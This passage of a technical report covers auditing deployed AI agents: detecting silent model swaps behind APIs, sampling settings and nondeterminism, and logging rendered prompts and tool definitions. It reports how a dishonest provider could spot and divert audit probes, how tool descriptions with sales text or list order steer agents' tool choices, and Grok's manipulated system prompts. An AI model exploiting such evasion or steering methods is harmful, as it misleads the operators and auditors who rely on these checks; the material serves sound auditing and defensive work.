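For each endpoint, they compared two adjacent windows of 24 hourly responses. They counted a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means the average log probability of a token moved by 1, which changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7. The invented example above, at 0.125, would not have counted. The 37 cases are therefore large shifts, and small updates could have been missed.

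Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 cases. Customers don't control the copy that a provider runs, though they might expect open-weight models to be the most stable kind because anybody can download them. Not every case matters to customers. At one endpoint, the decoded tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text.

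The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes. One of them was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for which Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 129 different backend fingerprints the following spring. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that most new fingerprints do not signal a large change in the model.

Chauvin and colleagues had no independent way to confirm the changes, so in June and July 2025 they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. Customers with well-documented suspicions could expect similar responses, so they need their own evidence.

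### Tests that need only the answers

Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Four other methods work with the returned text alone.

**Model Equality Testing** collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, such as an API in January and the same API in March. It compares two answers by counting the positions at which they differ. If the sources are the same, a January answer should resemble a March answer about as much as it resembles another January answer. The test combines these comparisons into one statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy. It needs many long answers, which makes it expensive, and trivial differences in formatting can mislead it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that it flagged one provider every time because the provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer. Restoring the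 space lowered the rate to 21%.

**B3IT** searches for prompts on which a model's two most probable next tokens are practically tied. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call these border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. At temperature zero, a model selects its most probable token, so it normally gives the same one-token answer every time. On a border input, tiny numerical fluctuations determine which token is selected, so both answers appear over repeated requests. Even a very small change to the model breaks the tie, and then only one answer appears.

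The tester first sends many random short prompts, three times each, and keeps those that produced more than one answer. They then send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the normal mix of answers. For every later check, they send each of the five prompts three times. If a prompt still has two equally likely answers, it gives three identical ones with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. Three identical answers from one prompt are therefore weak evidence of a change, but all five prompts would give identical answers by chance in only about 1 in 1,000 checks.

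On an extended version of the same benchmark, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.2 a year with hourly checks. The next best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one.

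B3IT and log-probability tracking compare an endpoint with its earlier behavior, so they need a measurement from before the change and cannot show whether the provider was serving the right model to begin with. The other two methods compare an endpoint with a copy of the claimed model that the tester runs. They need no earlier measurement but work only if the model's weights are public.

**The rank-based uniformity test** sends each of 100 ordinary prompts to the API once and to the local copy 100 times. It scores each answer by how highly the local model tends to rank the answer's tokens by likelihood. For each prompt, it then finds where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly, and a cluster at one end is evidence of a difference.

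Each run of Zhu and colleagues' test needs 100 short answers from the API and 10,000 generated locally. It reliably detected hidden system prompts that disabled a model's safety training, but mostly failed to detect 8-bit versions of two models, which store the weights less precisely to save memory.

**API-TAIL** addresses a problem with comparing an API to a single local copy, which is that honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, repetition penalties and default prompts. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how surprising its tokens are to the claimed model:

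*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) / √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprise of the token at position *t* (minus its log probability), *H*ₜ is the expected value of that surprise under the model's predicted distribution, and *σ*ₜ² is its variance. An answer whose total surprise is 12 above its expected value, with a standard deviation of 3, has a *z* of 4.

They next choose the single temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of honest settings, which shift all the answers together, while answers from another model remain as outliers. They then count the answers with a *z* above 3 and flag the endpoint if there are more than honest configurations would produce. They allow five to eight such answers out of 200, depending on the model and type of request.

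An audit of 200 requests costs under $0.16, plus two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test, with the same allowance for honest settings and a budget of 200 requests, detected none of the 10% substitutions on short answers.

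The worst result came when Qwen3.6-27B replaced its immediate successor, Qwen3.8-27B. API-TAIL caught this swap at most 7% of the time when the substitute's answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. This is worrying for operators because one release can easily be served in place of the next.

The methods also differ in what they count as a change. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. Mei and colleagues treat many such changes as legitimate and try not to flag them. API-TAIL is the better choice for a customer who suspects that a provider is billing for one model and serving another. For the furniture maker, a new default temperature could be what made a second payment more likely, so a test that flags any change suits her better.

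### Probe results as log entries

The operator or the agent developer can run such a test on a schedule and store the results beside the agent's logs. Nobody appears to have published a study of this practice, but the field study's method transfers easily. For the invoice agent, a small program would send "x" to the model every hour. Each entry would hold:

- the time, platform, region and account
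- the model name requested and the name returned
- the probe prompt and its settings
- the returned tokens with their log probabilities, or just the answer if the endpoint provides nothing else

The program should use the same gateway, account and region as the agent, or it may test a different group of servers. Raw numbers are more useful than a verdict of "changed" or "unchanged", because an investigator may want to apply a different threshold later.

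To date a change, the investigator compares adjacent 24-hour windows, as Chauvin and colleagues did. Suppose the model changes at noon on February 12 and the full difference between old and new is *D*. After *k* hours, the later window contains *k* new responses and 24 − *k* old ones, so *S* is about *D* × *k*/24. *S* peaks at *D* after 24 hours, when the boundary between the windows falls on the change, and then declines. If *D* is 2, *S* doesn't pass a threshold of 1.0 until midnight, but the investigator can still use the position of the peak to date the change to within a few hours.

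The investigator can then sort the agent's runs into those before and after noon on February 12. If the agent had already paid an invoice twice in early February, the new model can't be the whole explanation. If every double payment came after that time, she should look at what else happened around that date, including the developer's own releases and the provider's notices. She would still need reruns or a comparison of many slow-bank cases to show that the model caused the double payments.

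Starting early is important because the probes can show whether the model has changed since the January trial only if they cover that trial. A year of hourly probes is 8,760 short entries with no customer data, so the operator can keep them long after deleting the agent's messages.

An operator who ran no probes may still be able to detect a model change from the agent's own log if the model's weights are public. API-TAIL and the rank-based test work on ordinary requests and need only one API answer per prompt, so in principle an investigator could apply them to 200 prompts and answers recorded in March. The log must contain the exact rendered prompts and unedited answers. Neither team tested its method on agent runs, where prompts are long and often similar.

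### What the tests can miss

A positive result shows that something changed, but not what, because new weights, a new provider prompt and a new type of chip can all shift the probabilities. The size of the shift also doesn't reliably indicate how much the change matters. Chauvin and colleagues could detect a single step of retraining, which might have no effect on how the agent handles a bank timeout. Once a probe has shown when a change happened, the operator should repeat the January trial, including a few simulated timeouts.

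A negative result is even weaker evidence. Averages can hide a fault that affects few requests. Anthropic's misrouting began at a rate of 0.8%, at which a day of hourly probes would have had about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. At a steady 16%, roughly four of the 24 probes would have reached one, but *S* would have been only 0.16 *D*, so *D* would have had to exceed 6 to reach the field study's threshold. Individual outliers in the stored raw data might have revealed more.

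Log probabilities might have looked normal during Anthropic's compiler bug, because the bug occurred when the servers selected a token, after the model had calculated its probabilities. A probe that sends "x" also can't detect a rule that routes only suspicious requests to another model, or a setting that shortens only long answers.

Another limit is that these detection methods don't work on every endpoint. When Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also make single-token probes impossible. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. B3IT doesn't need log probabilities, but it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because it couldn't see the first output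 token.

Finally, a provider could recognise the probes. An hourly request consisting of "x" is conspicuous, and a dishonest provider could send it to the original model while a cheaper one answers everybody else. Chauvin and colleagues think this would risk detectable inconsistencies elsewhere, and that discovery would damage the provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. The rank-based test is harder to evade because its prompts look like normal traffic, although Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knew the method. Evasion matters most in a dispute over whether the provider cheated, because a provider that introduces a fault by accident, as Anthropic did, has no reason to treat the probes differently.

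## Sampling settings, reasoning effort and repeatability

Even if regular probes show that the model behind the invoice agent did not change between January and March, the agent could have behaved differently because the settings sent with each call changed. It could also have paid twice with every setting the same, because a language model often gives different answers to identical requests.

### What each setting controls

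Before a model selects a token, it gives each candidate a score. **Temperature**, *T*, controls how the server turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose that after the bank's timeout the model has only two candidates. One begins a call that checks the payment's status and has a score of 2, and the other begins a second payment and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the status check has a probability of 73% and the second payment 27%. At 0.5, the probabilities are 88% and 12%, so lowering the temperature cuts the rate of second payments by more than half.

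**Top-p** restricts the choice to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. With a top-p of 0.7 and a temperature of 1, the status check's probability exceeds the threshold by itself, so the agent never pays again at this point. **Top-k** keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

The **seed** is the starting value for the server's random number generator. In the example, the server could draw a number between 0 and 1 and select the status check if the number is below 0.73. The same seed gives the same draws, but the same tokens only if the probabilities also match. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, therefore describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result.

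A **token limit** caps the length of the output. Hidden reasoning counts towards it, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible text. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they first experiment with its reasoning models. A scaffold that ignores the mark may treat a truncated answer as complete, so the log should record both the limit and the reason the model stopped.

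**Reasoning effort** usually has named levels such as low, medium and high. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as a signal rather than a strict budget, so Claude still thinks about hard problems at a low level, but less. Lower effort also leads to fewer and terser tool calls. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort. For the invoice agent, the skipped check could be the status lookup that would have prevented the second payment.

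Effort can therefore matter as much as temperature to an investigator. As of April 2026, though, OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a model call included temperature, top-p, top-k, seed and the token limit, but not effort.

### The value sent and the value in force

A log that copies the settings from the agent's code shows what the developer asked for. The model may have run with something else.

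When a developer leaves out a setting, the provider fills in a default. Anthropic's default effort is high on most models but medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. A developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without ever setting the effort therefore changes the effort too, while the effort field in the log stays empty. A scaffold can also add its own default, and Anthropic has changed the default in Claude Code, its coding agent.

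A recorded reasoning effort level is hard to interpret without the model's name. Anthropic calibrated the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 differently from those of Sonnet 5, so "high" does not produce the same amount of thinking on both.

Newer models also accept fewer sampling settings. With Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, Anthropic stopped accepting temperature and top-p in the same request, according to its *Release Notes*. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error for any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log probabilities from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". Some GPT-6 models lack that level, so developers cannot track log probabilities on them.

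Some of the defaults and restrictions for OpenAI's older models come from developers' own tests. Users of OpenAI's forum compiled a table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, and another developer complained about the shifting defaults in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. Together with the companies' documentation, which for the newest models dates from November 2026, they give this picture:

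| Model | Default effort | A non-default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | Accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | High | Error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Can return an error |
| GPT-5.2 | None | Accepted at the default effort |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | Error at the default effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium | Accepted only if the effort is "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | Never accepted, because the model has no "none" level |

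A gateway can ignore an unsupported setting without returning an error, so the developer may not learn that the setting had no effect. For example, OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7. An agent that sends a temperature of 0 gets an answer at the default temperature, but its log shows 0.

Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its `reasoning.effort` parameter for Claude 4.6 and newer models. A developer who had sent "low" since the spring, and had not set the effort in another way, got the default effort before that date and low effort from then on. The log would show "low" throughout.

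Software libraries can also change settings before sending a request. Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort* documents a PHP library that offers six effort levels and translates them for each provider. For Google's Gemini models, for example, "None" becomes a reasoning budget of zero. The log should therefore hold the request as it left the developer's systems, after any such translation.

Finally, reasoning effort can change during a run. On GPT-6 and later models, a developer can raise or lower it by inserting an update between two responses, but OpenAI's API still returns the level set in the request. If a run starts at low effort and an update raises it to high, every later response still lists "low", and the change appears only in the recorded update.

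Other response fields do report the value that was applied. One example is `reasoning.context`, which determines whether the model can use its reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* tells developers to check it for the mode that applied. An agent developer has to find out whether a field reports the applied value before relying on it.

The easiest precaution is to send every supported setting, even when it matches the default. Anthropic says that sending the default effort to Claude models produces exactly the same behaviour as omitting it. The log should also record the number of reasoning tokens, which OpenAI returns with each response. If that number falls from several thousand to a few hundred on similar invoices while the recorded effort stays at "high", the record is probably wrong or something else has changed.

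### Why identical settings give different answers

The same request often produces different text when repeated, even at a temperature of 0, where the server makes no random draws.

The underlying reason is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token.

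*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the unpredictable timing of a graphics processor's cores explains little of the variation in order, contrary to what many engineers had believed. The company pointed out that a graphics processor returns exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times. A server that received the same set of requests would also return the same answers.

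A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with how busy the server is. The processor splits long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the order of addition and shifts the scores slightly. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, as with the border inputs that B3IT looks for, this shift can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

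To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

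The laboratory then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. For example, the processor now always splits a sum of 1,000 elements into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, instead of choosing a piece size to suit the workload. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical.

This made the server slower. In a separate test, one graphics processor running a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each:

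| Server configuration | Time |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26 seconds |
| Deterministic, first version | 55 seconds |
| Deterministic, with a faster attention calculation | 42 seconds |

The better version still took about 60% longer. Thinking Machines Lab attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimised code, so the lasting slowdown is probably smaller. Later the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) described a deterministic mode built on this work for SGLang, another open-source program for serving models.

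Even with deterministic serving, a different type of chip or software version can change the numbers, so the log must include both. Customers of a commercial API can't record either one or control the batch size, and some APIs don't allow a temperature of 0. One developer reported in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* that GPT-5 nano rejected every value except the default of 1.

### Repeatability over a long run

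Longer agent runs are harder to repeat because each step is another chance for a difference. If each step repeats with probability *q*, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps repeats with probability *q*ⁿ. With *q* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. For a 100-step run to repeat 95% of the time, each step would have to repeat about 99.95% of the time.

The Feynman experiment suggests that 0.99 is too high for long answers. The most common answer made up 7.8% of answers, so two picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time. Short tool calls probably match much more often, because the first 102 tokens were the same in every answer.

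Runs that produce different text can still take the same action. The invoice agent could phrase its reasoning in 80 ways and request the same status check each time. But the scaffold may add that text to later prompts, where a small difference can change another close decision. An investigator who reports that a run "repeated" should state whether the text or the actions repeated.

### Exact replay and repeated reruns

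When an investigator wants to reconstruct the double payment, she has three options:

- **Replay the recorded answers.** She feeds the model's logged answers and the bank's logged replies back through the scaffold, without calling the model. This always reproduces the run if the scaffold code is the same. It can show whether the thirty-second limit triggered the error, but not why the model asked to pay again.
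- **Recompute the answers.** She runs the model under the original conditions and expects the same tokens. This requires the model's weights and a deterministic server.
- **Rerun many times.** She accepts that individual answers will differ and measures how often the double payment recurs.

The log has to support whichever one she chooses:

| Recorded item | Replay | Recompute | Rerun many times |
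|---|---|---|---|
| Model's complete answers | Needed | Needed to check the match | Helpful for comparison |
| Tool results | Needed | Needed | Needed for a stand-in tool |
| Temperature, top-p, top-k, effort, token limit | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Seed | Not needed | Needed if the temperature is above 0 | Not needed |
| Serving software and type of chip | Not needed | Needed | Helpful |

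She should vary the seed across reruns. If she sent the recorded seed every time, the server might make the same draws, and 600 reruns would contain much less information than they appear to.

Suppose the log shows that the invoice agent ran at high effort in January and at medium in March. The investigator reruns the slow-bank case 600 times at each level and counts 12 double payments at medium and three at high. If effort made no difference, each of the 15 double payments would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. This is fair evidence that effort affects the rate of double payments, even if none of the 1,200 reruns matches the text of the original run.

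She can't always save money by rerunning only the call that went wrong, though. The second call in the invoice run may include the model's hidden reasoning from the first, which OpenAI returns in encrypted form. The API removes this reasoning if the request comes from another organisation or, from GPT-6.2 onwards, if someone has edited the earlier conversation. The request still succeeds, and the response field `input_transformations` helps developers find out why the reasoning is missing.

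Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* describe a stricter rule for Claude Fable 5.2. The API returns an error if a developer edits the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message and then sends back reasoning that came after the edited part. On that model, the investigator could not restore the missing warning in the payment tool's description and rerun the second call with the original reasoning. She would have to start again from the first call, with a stand-in bank that always times out.

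Rerunning a two-call run takes little compute. If the fault occurred at step 80 of 100, each rerun would need 80 calls, and if each step had a 0.99 chance of repeating, only about 45% of the reruns would reach step 80 by the original path.

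## Recording system prompts and tool definitions as the model received them

Rerunning an agent requires the rendered prompt, but the developer's files usually contain only pieces of it. Other pieces come from third parties.

### From template to rendered prompt

Suppose version 12 of the developer's template reads: "You pay invoices for {operator}. Today is {date}. Never pay more than {limit} on one invoice. Settle every due invoice before the end of the day." Besides the user's request and the tool results, the text that reaches the model can have four sources:

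| Piece | Who controls it | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | The agent developer | With a release |
| Variables such as the date, the user's name and the payment limit | A clock, a customer database, the operator's settings | Daily, or when somebody edits a setting |
| Project instruction files | The operator's staff | When somebody saves the file |
| The provider's own text | The model provider | At any time, possibly without notice |

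A project instruction file holds standing instructions that an agent reads from the folder it works in. The coding agent Claude Code looks for one called CLAUDE.md, and Codex looks for one called AGENTS.md. The furniture maker's bookkeeper might keep a similar file with notes on suppliers. If she adds on Monday that the timber yard charges interest from the due date, the model reads this on Tuesday and has a second reason to retry a payment that seems to have failed. The template is still version 12, as it was in January, and the developer has released nothing new.

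A scaffold can also fill in a variable incorrectly, producing an error that exists only in the rendered prompt. If the settings database doesn't respond, for example, a poorly written scaffold may leave the payment limit blank, and the model receives "Never pay more than on one invoice".

The text that the provider adds is the hardest part to record. According to Anthropic's documentation, its API adds a system prompt when a request includes tools. OpenAI has published the prompt format of its open-weight gpt-oss models, in which a system message gives the model's identity and knowledge cutoff, the current date and the reasoning effort before the developer's instructions. Providers' own apps add much more. Ezell and colleagues report that in September 2024 Anthropic used a system prompt to tell Claude 3.5 Sonnet not to call events after its knowledge cutoff unverified or rumoured. They point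 out that such a prompt may be missing when a developer uses the API, so a test in the app can't replace a test of the agent.

Developers can roughly check whether a provider adds text to a request by comparing their own token count with the number of input tokens the provider returns with each answer. If the developer counts 1,840 tokens and the provider reports 2,190, the extra 350 probably include text the provider added. If the gap later grows to 600 for the same request, the provider has probably changed something. The check can't show what the added text was, and it misses any text the provider leaves out of its count.

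### Where to capture the text

As with the settings, the best record of the prompt is a copy of the request as it leaves the developer's systems. A copy from the template store lacks the variables' values. A copy of the scaffold's list of messages includes them, but a software library may still merge messages or cut old ones to make the request fit. If a gateway adds its own instructions, the gateway's copy of the outgoing request is better because it includes them. A developer who runs an open-weight model can also save the exact tokens that enter the model.

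To save space, some developers may prefer to log the template's version and the values of its variables, then render the prompt again when somebody asks for it. This works only if they also keep every instruction file and the code that rendered the original prompt, and a mistake may go unnoticed. For example, if the code fetches today's date, a prompt rebuilt in June for a run in March will contain the wrong date.

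The pieces are still worth logging beside the rendered text, because they show where each sentence came from. The investigator can see in the rendered prompt that the model read a warning about interest. The log of pieces shows that the warning came from the bookkeeper's file, last saved on Monday afternoon, so the developer doesn't need to fix the template. Storage is a small problem, because the scaffold can save a long prompt once and refer to it by its hash.

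### When the text changes during a run

Every tool result makes the next prompt longer. Many scaffolds have a model summarise the earlier conversation before the prompt outgrows the context window, and then replace that conversation with the summary.

Suppose this happens while the invoice agent is working through 200 invoices. One payment has timed out, and the summary records it as "payment failed, try again". From then on, the model receives only that description of the payment. An investigator with the complete message history sees the timeout and may assume that it was still in the model's input when the agent paid again.

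For each summary, the log should therefore hold:

- the call before which the scaffold made the replacement, and what triggered it
- the messages it removed and the full text of the summary
- the model, settings and prompt that produced the summary, since this is a model call with a configuration of its own
- anything the scaffold put back afterwards, such as a freshly read instruction file

Developers may not be able to record everything the model received. OpenAI's API can compress a conversation on its own servers and return the result in a form that developers can't read. The log can then record that the compressed version replaced the conversation, and when, but not the content the model received.

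The text can also change for reasons other than a summary. The date may change if a run passes midnight, and the bookkeeper may save her file while the agent is working. A developer who logs the prompt once per run will miss both changes. Logging it for every call is safer, and takes little storage if the scaffold stores only what differs from the previous call.

### Three changes to Grok's prompt

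Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, also answers posts on the social network X. Three changes to its instructions caused public controversy in 2025. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed two of them on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

In February, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders knew the wording only because Grok would display its instructions to users. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, wrote on X that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out.

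In May 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt became apparent from its answers, which began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one case, reported in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics. xAI's statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout 'White Genocide'*, said that somebody had modified the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It added that the change had bypassed its code review for prompts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

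xAI could date the change so closely that its systems had probably recorded it, even though nobody reviewed it. xAI's statement described the new instruction without quoting it, and outsiders had little else to examine. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the replies stopped within a few hours, many were deleted, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. xAI then promised stricter checks and began to publish its prompts.

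The third incident, on July 8, best shows why the rendered prompt matters. After Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler, xAI reversed recent changes to the prompt, The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Four days later, xAI instead blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it said had added a set of discarded instructions that stayed active for 16 hours. Some of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and identified the responsible lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions.

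If that account is right, an investigator who read only the current template would have missed the cause, because the code that assembled the prompt had added the lines. The experiments also required the full text the model had received. xAI published no logs with any of its three explanations, so outsiders can rely only on its statements about who or what made the changes.

### How much a small edit matters

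These changes to Grok gave it plainly different orders. Several experiments have tested gentler edits that keep the meaning, and their results vary widely.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) studied agents that could choose their own activity, testing two models on two rewordings of each of two prompts, for 80 runs in all. One model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run probing the boundaries of its environment under the original prompts, but only 0.0 to 0.1 under the reworded ones. In a scenario about education, a Qwen model said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. If each share comes from ten runs, the drop to 0% is good evidence that the rewording had an effect, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, but the rise to 100% is weak evidence, because the corresponding figure is about 9%.

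Repeating a run doesn't reveal this kind of sensitivity. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to pick and rank 20 genes from the same table of data, using two prompts with nearly the same meaning. For some models, each prompt gave very stable lists when repeated, but the two prompts' lists had almost nothing in common. Some of that difference may have been justified, because the prompts differed slightly in emphasis. Still, an investigator who reruns the invoice agent 600 times with an almost correct prompt could get a consistent answer that is wrong for the original prompt.

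Other results are more reassuring. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tested agents that play the part of human participants in experiments. Paraphrasing their role, background and task moved the benchmark's score by at most 8.8 percentage points, whereas changing the agent's design moved it by more than 32. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) used the same design of paraphrases and found a narrower margin:

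| Model and experiment | Range across three wordings (points) | Range across four agent designs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, Study 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Nemo, Study 8 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Study 2 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Study 8 | 13.3 | 24.4 |

Wording mattered less than design in every row, but its effect ranged from about a sixth to three quarters as large.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) ran nine models under four system-prompt conditions. The prompts shifted the models' scores but not the gap between the leading models and the rest. The stable gap helps someone who ranks models, but the furniture maker is comparing one agent with its earlier self, so the shift in scores matters to her.

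She could test whether a changed sentence matters with a method from *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which examined purchasing agents. Besides 24 paraphrases of the user's standing instruction, it used eight "placebo" edits, which changed only irrelevant details such as the order of clauses. Similar edits for the invoice agent would show how much the rate of double payments varies when nothing important has changed. If swapping two clauses raises the rate as much as adding the end-of-day instruction, she has no good reason to blame that instruction.

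The exact wording of a system prompt also determines what counts as a mistake by the agent. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a career-reflection agent's behaviour with its system prompt in two studies. The first prompt required the agent to end each session by writing a summary for the participant, while the second required it to have participants summarise their own themes. An agent that wrote the summary itself would follow the first prompt but violate the second, so a reader could not tell whether it had made a mistake from a log that omitted the prompt.

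### How tool descriptions steer the model

Tool definitions also reach the model as text. Developers usually send them as structured data, which the provider's server converts. The gpt-oss format, for example, turns each definition into something like a line of TypeScript. The log should record the definitions as the developer sent them, since only people who run the model themselves can see the converted version.

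Until a model uses a tool, its only information about that tool is the description, so the description strongly affects which tool it picks. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two copies of the same tool. They added a sentence to one copy's description with a claim that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and an instruction to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%.

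Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, separated the effects of praise, factual claims and list order. In each trial, a model received one request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one tool. Wang fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data, and ran every trial with the listings in both orders. The praise made no checkable claim, as in "A world-class weather forecast tool".

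| What Wang changed | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Added four kinds of praise to one tool | Picked 44 points more often | Picked 43 points more often |
| Listed one of two identical tools first | Picked 72 points more often | Picked 72 points more often |
| Praised a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the task | Picks rose from 16% to 51% | Picks rose from 0% to 21% |

Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much the listing praised it. Presenting the limits as separate fields, without sales text, raised nano's share of correct choices on numeric limits from 49% to 88%.

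Wang tested two small models and calls the results provisional until blind ratings of the phrases are complete. An exploratory study of five models found a similar effect for praise but not for order, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the tool listed second. The log should therefore record each tool's position in the list along with its description.

After a timeout, the invoice agent has to decide whether to look up the payment's status before paying again, not which of several rival payment tools to use. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) studied a decision closer to this one in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. They gave six open-weight models questions in five wordings, with tools that returned the same answers for every wording. On questions about molecules, models that called the tool were almost always right, so accuracy depended on whether they called it. Phi-4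 averaged 75% with the tools available and 98% when the tool's report was already in the prompt.

They describe a model's accuracy under a wording *w* as

acc(*w*) = *a*⁰ + *c*(*a*¹ − *a*⁰)

where *c* is the share of episodes in which the model calls a tool, *a*¹ is its accuracy in those episodes and *a*⁰ is its accuracy in the others, all measured under *w*. The same identity works for the invoice agent, with the rate of double payments in place of accuracy. Suppose that the agent never pays twice after a status lookup and pays twice in 10% of timeouts without one. If it looks up the status 95% of the time, it pays twice in 0.5% of timeouts. If a shorter description of the lookup tool reduces lookups to 80%, the rate is 2%, four times as high. A tester who read a handful of transcripts would probably notice nothing, because the agent still checks four times out of five.

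On questions about molecules, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that tools made the gaps between models depend more on wording. They no longer detected this effect when they used a second tool description, or when they declared the tools through the model's own tool-calling format instead of describing them in plain text. On questions about tables and mathematics, where the model had to combine the tools' results, the decision to call a tool explained little. The log should record which format the scaffold used and should not treat the two formats as equivalent.

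### Tool lists that change during a run

The developer of the invoice agent wrote its three tool definitions. Many other agents get theirs from outside companies through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. The scaffold requests the list of tools from a program called an MCP server, then passes their names, descriptions and schemas to the model. Whoever runs the server can change the list at any time, without a new release of the agent.

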